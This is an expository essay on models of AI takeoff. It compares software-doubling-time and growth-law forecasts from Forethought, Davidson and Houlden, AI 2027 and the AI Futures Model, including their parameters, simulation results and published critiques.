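# Software-doubling-time models of AI takeoff and the assumptions they leave out

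## What it means for AI software to double, and why the next doubling may be faster or slower

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last, and much of their disagreement concerns AI software. Developers already improve this software at a rapid and fairly steady rate. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one, which is also likely to be harder to find. In one family of models, forecasters weigh these two effects by considering how long software takes to double in efficiency and whether each further doubling will take more or less time than the last.

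Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to build and run AI systems, and they increase it by buying more or better chips. In these takeoff models, software covers every other source of progress: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and the tools around the model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was more or less GPT-2 with more compute. ChatGPT came from modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation, a software gain that nobody knows how to quantify.

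Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also collect estimates of efficiency growth, including threefold a year for pretraining (the long first phase of training) and tenfold for the whole process. With the threefold figure, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. The multiplication is approximate because some efficiency gains depend on scale. One estimate in their survey has pretraining efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

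### What a doubling measures

Software has no natural unit, so researchers measure its progress by comparing how much compute it took to reach a fixed result at two dates. A doubling time is a convenient way to state the resulting rate of change. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of roughly 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Threefold and tenfold growth a year correspond to doubling times of about 7.6 and 3.6 months, respectively.

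All of these figures measure training efficiency, but a takeoff model needs to measure how much research the AI systems can do. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI copies on the same hardware. An improvement that halves the compute needed to run a model counts directly. One that makes the model cleverer has to be converted into the number of extra copies that would have sped up AI research by the same amount.

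The headline doubling time depends a good deal on this conversion. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency and shortens it to 6 to allow for improvements made after pretraining. It then halves that to 3 months, reasoning that more efficient training makes more capable models possible and that these are worth more than extra copies. The evidence for halving it comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and Forethought calls such assumptions speculative. So a 6-month doubling time in one source and a 3-month one in another may describe the same pace of progress in different units.

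### Why the ratio outweighs the starting pace

The doubling ratio, q, is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months and q stays constant, n doublings take 6 × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months, or 6n months when q is 1. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold improvement, and the time they take depends on q as follows.

| Doubling ratio | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Length of the tenth |
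|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months | 19 months | about a week |
| 1 | 18 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 156 months | 31 months |

At a ratio of 0.7 the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 20 months.

Changing the length of the first doubling only scales the whole timeline in proportion. If the first doubling takes 12 months instead of 6, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings still take only 39 months, compared with 60 at a steady 6 months each. If the first takes 3 months and the ratio is 1.2, ten doublings take 78 months, which is slower than the steady case despite the faster start. The three ratios are hard to tell apart early on. With a first doubling of 6 months, three doublings take 13 months at a ratio of 0.7, 18 at a ratio of 1 and 22 at a ratio of 1.2, a spread that measurements as imprecise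 as Epoch AI's could easily hide.

Each time AI software doubles in efficiency, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. Research also gets harder if the second doubling takes three papers, but two researchers would finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers kept growing by half each time, each doubling would take three quarters as long as the one before, and the entire infinite series would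 finish eight months after the start.

### The growth law

Most of these models express the same contest with an equation from the economics of innovation. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) responded to earlier models that predicted faster growth from a larger research effort, which had not happened in industrialised countries. In Jones's version, long-run growth depends on factors such as the rate of population growth. A research force of fixed size makes ever slower proportional progress, so the force must grow to keep that progress steady.

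For AI software, with experiment compute (the compute that researchers use to test ideas) as a second input, the law reads:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side of the equation is how much researchers add to S, the level of software, per unit of time. L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and a is a constant set to match the initial pace. The three Greek letters matter most, and Forethought's median assumptions, α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, illustrate what each one does.

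Alpha (α) is labour's share of the research input, with experiment compute making up the rest. At 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles the research input, while doubling labour alone raises it by 41%. Multiplying the two terms assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, which Forethought flags as an important assumption. A thousand times the labour with the same compute gives about 32 times the research input. If experiments were a hard bottleneck, most of that extra labour might add nothing.

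Lambda (λ) stands for duplicated effort, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and wait for one another's results. When λ is 0.6, doubling the research input raises the pace of progress by about 52%. When α and λ are both applied, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises the pace by 23%.

Beta (β) measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. If inputs stay the same and β is 0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If β is 1, the same inputs add the same absolute amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Constant inputs would sustain exponential growth only if β were 0.

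### From the law to the doubling ratio

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company. After that, labour consists of AI copies, and better software means more copies or better ones. The models therefore set L proportional to S: L = dS, where d is a constant. They also hold C fixed to isolate the effect of software.

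Under Forethought's definition, software is proportional to effective research labour because it doubles whenever that labour does. Other measures of software need an argument for this proportionality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers two cases. If all gains make AI cheaper to run, proportionality follows directly. If the gains make training more efficient, and so yield more capable systems, proportionality holds only if effective researchers grow in step with efficiency, an assumption the paper describes as potentially questionable.

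The derivation takes four steps.

1. Put L = dS into the law and gather everything constant, including C, into a single number k. The result is dS/dt = k × S^(1 + λα − β).
2. Divide both sides by S to get the proportional growth rate, k × S^(λα − β).
3. Doubling time varies inversely with the growth rate, so it is proportional to S^(β − λα).
4. Compare the doubling time at 2S with the doubling time at S. The constants cancel, and the ratio is 2^(β − λα).

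The growth rate changes during each doubling as well as between doublings, but it changes by the same proportion every time, so the ratio is exact.

The next doubling, then, takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. Beta lengthens it, because ideas have become harder to find. The product λα shortens it, because there is more labour to find them, less what duplication and the lack of extra compute take away. The ratio is below 1 exactly when λα is larger than β. Dividing by β, which is positive, gives the condition in its usual form:

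r = λα / β > 1

This r is the returns to software research. If human researchers do the work, their number grows exponentially and compute stays fixed, the law implies that S^β eventually grows in proportion to L^(λα). Software then doubles r times each time cumulative research labour doubles, so r can be estimated from two historical growth rates, one for software and one for research labour. The published ranges for r extend both above and below 1.

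Other papers state the same condition differently. Cunningham and colleagues add up two feedback effects, that of existing software on new discoveries (1 − β in this notation) and that of more capable AI on new discoveries (λα). They find that growth accelerates in a self-sustaining way when the sum exceeds 1, is exponential when it equals 1, and fizzles out when it is below 1. Their version lets the strengths of these effects change over time, so it allows for a spurt of acceleration that later dies away. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the full exponent on S once labour depends on software. He calls this growth exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to software research. In the notation above it equals 1 + λα − β, and it passes 1 at the same point as those returns.

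An r above 1 means each doubling is faster than the last, but doesn't determine how much faster. Chan and colleagues give an example without a compute term, using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If training efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Forethought's median values give an r of 1.2, not far below the 1.4 in that example, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, so it takes 20 doublings for the pace of progress to double. Most of the early speed in Forethought's model comes from a one-off jump when AI takes over the research.

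Most of the gap comes from λα. If r stays at 1.4 but λα falls to Forethought's 0.3, the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.94. A tenfold speed-up then takes about 40 doublings and roughly six years, compared with a year and a half in the example. The higher value is also questionable, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. λ is supposed to represent duplicated effort, which would make the pace less than double. The 17 months are better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

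### When the sum reaches infinity

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, published a version of this idea in 1985, before the economic models. In its simplest form, as Ord retells it, computing speed doubles on a regular schedule, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. Every doubling in speed makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year, and computing speed becomes infinite after 4 years. This example concerns hardware, but its arithmetic is that of the software models with λα = 1 and β = 0, which means no duplicated effort, no compute bottleneck, and ideas that never get harder to find.

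In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, and every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In his equations, spending on machines enlarges the research community, and a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. The equations therefore reach infinity in a finite time, which depends on the budget. It takes 4.62 years if a year's spending, at starting prices, would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending, and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Solomonoff wrote that such results usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and from the 11-year case he concluded only that a hundredfold growth in research capacity was very likely.

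If each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He compares it to a singularity in physics, a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that point. The curve may still describe events well over many factors of ten before it fails, much as exponential growth describes the early stages of an epidemic. Chan and colleagues argue that it must fail because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also caution that these growth models may be unreliable long before then, because economists have tested them against growth of a few percent a year, and growth would be far faster in a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from AI improving AI software, with no growth in compute).

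### What the bare law leaves out

The equation with L proportional to S and C fixed is a starting point that different models amend in different ways. In its bare form it makes these simplifications:

- **Partial automation.** AI does all the research from the first day. The law has no period in which AI handles some tasks and humans the rest.
- **Compute growth.** Experiment compute stays where it was when full automation arrived, although AI companies have been adding compute every year.
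- **Hiring.** Human researchers contribute nothing to L, however many of them a company employs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.
- **Training time.** A software improvement turns into extra research labour at once. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and the law has no term for generation time, the time for one full round of the loop in which AI builds better AI.
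- **Limits.** The values of α, λ and β never change, so software can go on doubling for ever on the same hardware.

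## The view that doublings shorten once AI research is automated

In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI could make AI progress faster and faster without additional chips. In a second Forethought paper that August, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated how fast that progress would become and how far it would go. Both papers separate two effects. Full automation of AI research adds an enormous workforce, which raises the pace of progress once. After that, the feedback loop between software and research labour determines whether the pace rises or falls.

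### The jump and the loop

Eth and Davidson expect a jump because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, and the company can use the same hardware to run copies once training ends. They estimated in early 2025 that this hardware would support hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues, who include both Eth and Davidson, later reached a similar figure in a different way. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human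 researchers.

These numbers hold only if expert-level AI needs about as little computation to run as today's systems. The first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson point out that ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect efficiency gains to reduce this requirement soon after full automation.

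Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, and they give only a rough estimate of the jump, from software doubling every six months to doubling every month or two. They chose six months as the midpoint between two estimates. The first is that training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The second is that the price of running a model of fixed ability had halved about every 4 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

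After the jump, the outcome depends on r, the returns to software research. Suppose software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson call the slowing case a fizzle, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They liken this, very roughly, to the current rate of improvement in the best AI systems, which also benefit from growing hardware. A fizzle could therefore still bring a year of progress at something like today's pace, starting from systems that can already do all AI research.

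Steady exponential growth would require r to be exactly 1, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that human reactions might still keep growth close to exponential. People might restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and lift the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their COVID measures.

They worry most about a shortage of experiment compute and the months it takes to train each new model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, so they expect these obstacles to slow the loop but not necessarily stop it. Allowing for constant compute, they put r at roughly 0.5 to 2. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least "decently likely" if hardware stays constant, and that nobody can be confident either way. By 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity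 gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although the newest systems were probably approaching it.

### A simulation in four lines

Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI research is fully automated. They assume that from then on AI does all the research at one company, compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks. Each pass through their program simulates one software doubling in four steps.

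1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the current doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
4. Lower r by a constant, namely its starting value divided by the number of doublings between the starting level of software and its limit.

The multiplier in step 3 is the doubling ratio 2^(β − λα) written in different letters. Here p stands for λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour suddenly doubles. Since r = λα/β, we have β = p/r, so β − λα = p/r − p = p(1/r − 1). Davidson and Houlden prefer this form because it has fewer parameters and they can estimate them from the available evidence. Whether doublings shorten or lengthen still depends only on r, while p determines how strongly.

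Step 4 keeps the number of doublings finite. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so r is half its starting value after half of the doublings and zero when software reaches its limit. At that point, no amount of further research improves software.

### The inputs

The program needs starting values for four quantities. Davidson and Houlden set a range for each and run the program many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

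| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The distributions over the first three ranges are log-uniform, so the initial speed-up, for example, is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The distribution for the distance to the limits is uniform.

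The speed-up depends on how capable AI is when the modelled period begins. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which multiplies research labour by 900. But their median estimate of the speed-up is a factor of 8. They based it on surveys, interviews and a simple economic calculation, and say it errs on the conservative side.

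They calculate the first doubling time by dividing software's recent doubling time by the speed-up. They take the recent doubling time to be 3 months, after adjusting Epoch AI's figure of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency. At the median, the first doubling after full automation takes three eighths of a month, or about 11 days.

The range for r is based on data from image-recognition research, with several adjustments up and down, and implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the jump. The median p of 0.3 is the product of the median λ and α in the growth law. Eth and Davidson's examples left out duplicated effort, which in effect set p to 1. With p at 0.3, an r of 3 makes each doubling take 87% as long as the last instead of 63%, and an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 9% longer than the last instead of 35% longer. The August paper therefore gives milder explosions and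 fizzles for the same r.

The program draws r and p independently, although λα is part of both. For a given r, a high draw of p implies a high β, meaning that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Davidson and Houlden defend this by saying that their best evidence concerns r directly. Someone who is fairly sure of r and learns that p is high should conclude that β is high too.

The distance to the limits of software efficiency is the most speculative input. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate equals 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency.

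### What the median values produce

Running the program by hand requires converting the 11 years into software doublings. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and put its rate at four doublings a year. A year of total progress therefore equals eight software doublings, so the median limit of 11 years is 88 doublings away.

With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the first multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97. The first doubling takes just over 11 days and the second takes 11. Because r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way down, after about 15 doublings. This happens a little under five months after full automation. A doubling then takes just under 9 days, so progress is a third faster than it was right after the jump. Doublings lengthen from there, and the pace returns to its starting level after about nine months. By the end of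 the year each doubling takes 17 days, still more than five times as fast as before automation.

Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, equivalent to 4.4 years of total progress. If the pace had stayed at eight times its recent level, software would have doubled 32 times, equivalent to 4 years. On the median values, nearly all of the speed therefore comes from the initial jump. The loop does little more than offset the slowdown that would occur without a growing workforce, in which each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before.

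A different r changes the picture. The table below gives the same calculation for three starting values, with the other inputs at their medians.

| Starting r | Second doubling as a multiple of the first | Shortest doubling | Doublings in the first year | Total progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 11 days | 12 | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 9 days | 35 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 5 hours | 82 | 10.3 years |

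With r at 0.6, the benefit of the jump has almost gone after a year, when a doubling takes 2.6 months. With r at 2.4, acceleration continues for seven twelfths of the distance, or about 51 doublings, which take less than four months in total. The first 24 take more than three months and the next 27 take less than two weeks. The four steps set no minimum length for a doubling, but it is hard to see how any company could test an idea and build it into a working system in five hours, so the extreme runs deserve less trust than the moderate ones.

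The assumption that r falls in a straight line matters as much as r's starting value. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached its limit, each doubling would take 0.97 times as long as the last, and software would complete all 88 doublings in about ten and a half months. The median case would then produce 11 years of progress in its first year instead of 4.4. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption could easily be very wrong. Returns might hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or collapse long before it, for example because many of the remaining gains require huge experiments for which there is no compute.

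### From software progress to total progress

The headline results are about total AI progress, to which software and compute have recently contributed about equally. The simulation holds compute constant, so all progress must come from software. One year of total progress therefore equals two years' worth of software progress at the recent pace, and compressing three years of total progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings, in twelve months.

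Davidson and Houlden found a 57% chance that at least three years of total progress would fit into one year, and a 41% chance that it would fit into four months. The chance of fitting ten years of progress was 18% for one year and 12% for four months. They round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. In variants that add retraining time or a gradual approach to full automation, the chance of three years of progress in one year stays close to 60%, but gradual automation raises the chance of ten years in one to 32%.

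The 60% largely reflects the range chosen for the initial speed-up. For 24 doublings in a year at a constant pace, software would have to double every half month, six times as fast as it has recently. The initial speed-up is drawn from a range of 2 to 32, and it is at least 6 in about 60% of draws. Some runs with a smaller speed-up still reach 24 doublings because r is high, and some with a larger one fall short because r is low, but these cases nearly cancel out. To fit ten years of progress into one, the limits must be more than ten years of progress away, and r must stay favourable until software is close to them unless the initial speed-up is very large.

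Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Six years of progress corresponds to a million-fold increase in effective compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that such an increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AI copies (30 million instead of 30,000, for example), each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

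Davidson and Houlden think the meaningful lesson is less precise than the percentages. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and potentially more than ten times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI, because 30 years of progress would require about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

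The conversion from software progress to total progress changes if compute keeps growing. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates how much automation would speed up progress without a software intelligence explosion, assuming compute keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate. His quick best guess is that software would improve 3.3 times as fast. Compute would still contribute half of the original rate of progress, so total progress would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1 times as fast. With constant compute, as in the simulation, the same software gain would make total progress about 1.65 times as fast.

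In the calculator, the loop still speeds up progress when r is below 1. In that case, Davidson makes the speed-up proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. AI that improves AI can therefore make progress several times faster, even if it never makes progress accelerate without limit.

### Omissions and their direction

Davidson and Houlden call the assumption of constant compute obviously conservative, because AI companies would probably still be adding hardware. Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion is more likely in reality than in their argument for the same reason.

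Other simplifications make the forecast too fast. AI systems that fall short of full automation may already have found the easiest improvements before the simulation starts, leaving software closer to its limits and r lower. Davidson and Houlden say that the main simulation overstates the explosion for this reason, although they had already lowered r to account for some of the earlier progress. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has so far. They call this arguably aggressive, because companies may have to use a lot of compute to generate high-quality data, but it would be conservative if someone found designs that make better use of scale. The paper also assumes that humans won't pause development. It doesn't call this assumption aggressive, but any pause would slow progress.

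They are unsure whether some omissions make their forecast too fast or too slow. They treat AI capability as a single number and extrapolate from past research effort, without modelling how automated researchers would actually improve software. They also assume smooth trends. A radical new approach could make progress much faster than the simulation allows, and the current approach could stop working shortly after full automation, so they expect that they have underestimated the chances of both very fast and very slow progress.

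Data is a more serious gap than the paper suggests. In an online discussion of the simulation, one reader pointed out that much recent progress had come from using up an existing stock of text, which automated researchers cannot enlarge by thinking harder. Davidson agreed that the lack of careful thought about data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He wrote that AI systems would have to produce their own training material and would probably have nothing as easy to use as the internet. But internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical skills, so material that AI designed to teach them might work much better.

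### Whether the formality outruns the evidence

Another reader in the same discussion objected that the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed. For instance, its estimate of the distance to the limits rests partly on a guess that AI could improve on the brain's learning algorithm by a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the factor could not be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The estimate also includes a 3- to 300-fold gain from better data, which raises the same question. Some of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five AI researchers to guess. The reader worried that people who only skimmed the paper would mistake its equations and probability distributions for evidence.

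Davidson replied that the model is only a few lines of code and that anyone can see how its inputs lead to its results. He argued that the limits of software really are very uncertain and that a forecast should reflect this, though he conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty. Some of the numbers came from guesses by people with relevant expertise, which he called particularly untrustworthy but still somewhat informative. He thought leaving out the mathematics would have made the forecast worse, because other people could not have checked the reasoning or tried their own inputs. He added stronger warnings to the paper and removed a claim that it estimated "exactly" how big an explosion would be.

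He also tested how much the limits matter by raising the upper end of his estimate by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The critic's doubts about the limits therefore weaken the ten-year figure much more than the three-year one. But the three-year figure depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The mathematics shows what would follow from a jump of 8 but gives no reason to expect one, and the evidence for the speed-up consists largely of surveys and rough calculations.

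## The view that AI research judgement decides the pace: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden express every improvement in AI as a number of extra researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, considers this unit unnatural. Once AI writes all the code, the group expects a shortage of compute for experiments to hold research back, so adding more coders would help little. Better judgement would still help, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. The group calls this skill research taste, which covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its current model, the speed of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

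That model replaced two earlier ones from April 2025. The group has published a list of the errors in its earlier timeline forecast, with a rough estimate of how many years each one shifted it.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The earlier models supported AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and superintelligence follows during 2027. The timeline model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is AI that does as much as a company's coding staff would if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The takeoff model forecast how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

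The simpler version of the timeline model extrapolated AI's time horizon on software tasks. To measure this, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, records how long people take on each task and works out the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes about four in five of the tasks that take a person an hour. In METR's extrapolation, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The AI 2027 model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and an option in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

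Kokotajlo defends that option in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's description of its current model. A time horizon is most naturally read as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. On that reading, an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Anyone who expects such an AI one day must therefore expect horizon growth to outpace steady doubling, either gradually or in a sudden jump.

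The argument leaves open when the steepening starts. In the AI 2027 model's accelerating option, it starts immediately, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, infinitely many fit into 50 months, and the starting horizon matters less than it would with steady doublings. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. At a steady five months per doubling, an AI that starts with a horizon of one hour gets there in 37 months, and one that starts at one minute takes 66. With the accelerating curve, they take 27 and 38 months, so a starting horizon sixty times shorter adds less than a year instead of nearly two and a half.

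### The critique by titotal

Much of the criticism of AI 2027 concerned this curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) argued that the conceptual case for it was flawed and that the forecast ignored many important variables. The steady option drew similar criticism, because the model also bent that curve upwards by assuming that AI would speed up research long before it could replace the coders.

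The project estimated the speed-up from AI at the time and from a superhuman coder, and the model interpolated these intermediate speed-ups between the two. An AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, got half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made software research five times as fast, AI at the halfway point would already make it more than twice as fast.

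Lifland released an improved version of the model in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected most of the criticisms and admitted a few outright errors. With Lifland's inputs, fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo still thought the model worth publishing, because forecasters who use a model alongside their intuition do better than those who use intuition alone. That is a fair defence of modelling in general but a weaker defence of this model, since the corrections nearly doubled the median wait from April 2025, from 28 months to 55.

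### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model divided the remaining progress into milestones. The first, the superhuman AI researcher, corresponds to full automation of AI research. The next, the superintelligent AI researcher, exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

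The forecasters estimated how long the human staff would need to cross each gap between milestones without AI help. They also estimated the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, at the start and end of each gap. A simulation then divided the human time by an uplift that rose along the way. Suppose humans would need four years to cross a gap, and AI makes research 5 times as fast at its start and 25 times as fast at its end. If uplift rises by the same proportion with each equal step of progress, the crossing takes just under five months.

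The project describes the resulting acceleration by how long uplift takes to double, which differs from the doubling time of software or of the time horizon. With median inputs, each doubling of uplift took about 0.66 times as long as the one before, which the project rounds to 0.7.

The evidence for this steep acceleration was thin. The model held compute constant, and the project now describes its estimate of diminishing returns as crude. The forecasters had worked backwards from their own guess at how long humans would need to cross the first gap, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher.

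### How the AI Futures Model works

The project's December 2025 model covers the whole path in three stages, using one set of equations. In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding until it becomes an automated coder, able to replace a company's whole coding staff. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which must also be very fast and cheap to run. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which completes the automation of AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, although in some runs progress stalls and reaching superintelligence requires more compute.

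The central equation is a version of the growth law:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software, which this model measures by training efficiency, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. X is experiment throughput, or how much experimental work the company completes. T is research taste, which determines how much the company gains from each experiment.

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and neither can fully replace the other. Even infinite coding labour would speed up research by only a limited factor, unlike in Forethought's version of the law. The project's estimate of that factor is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 2 to 201.

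Coding labour has bottlenecks of its own. The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI learns to do more of them as effective compute grows, but the tasks that still need humans limit total output. If AI did half the tasks at negligible cost and the human coders all moved to the other half, total coding labour would rise 2.8-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of that number, because coders working in parallel get in one another's way, leaving a 1.7-fold gain. Automating 90% of the tasks would give a 5.6-fold gain after the same adjustment. The compute bottleneck still limits how much these gains speed up research.

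Better taste avoids this bottleneck because it multiplies throughput. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the model averages taste across all human and AI researchers. This average rises slowly while AI displaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

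### When better taste is enough on its own

The project asks whether improvements in taste could make progress accelerate after full automation, with no further gains in coding and no extra compute. It calls this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With compute fixed, effective compute grows only through software, so T grows as S^m. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β, meaning that AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out. This is the same condition as before, with m in place of λα.

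Taste, and with it uplift, doubles once for every 1/m doublings of software. Each doubling of uplift therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 1.2 times as long at Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. Because this factor is above 1, there is no taste-only singularity in the median case. At those values, each doubling of software takes only 5% longer than the last. This is the same slowdown, since software has to double about four times for uplift to double once.

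The uplift ratio is better for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how researchers measure software. If one forecaster counts twice as many software doublings as another for the same progress, both m and β halve and the ratio doesn't change. In Davidson and Houlden's notation the ratio equals 2^(1/r − 1), so we can also convert each model's ratio into a value of r, the returns to software research.

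| Model, with median inputs | Length of each uplift doubling relative to the last | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff model | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, at full automation | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| AI Futures Model, taste alone | 1.2 | 0.8 |

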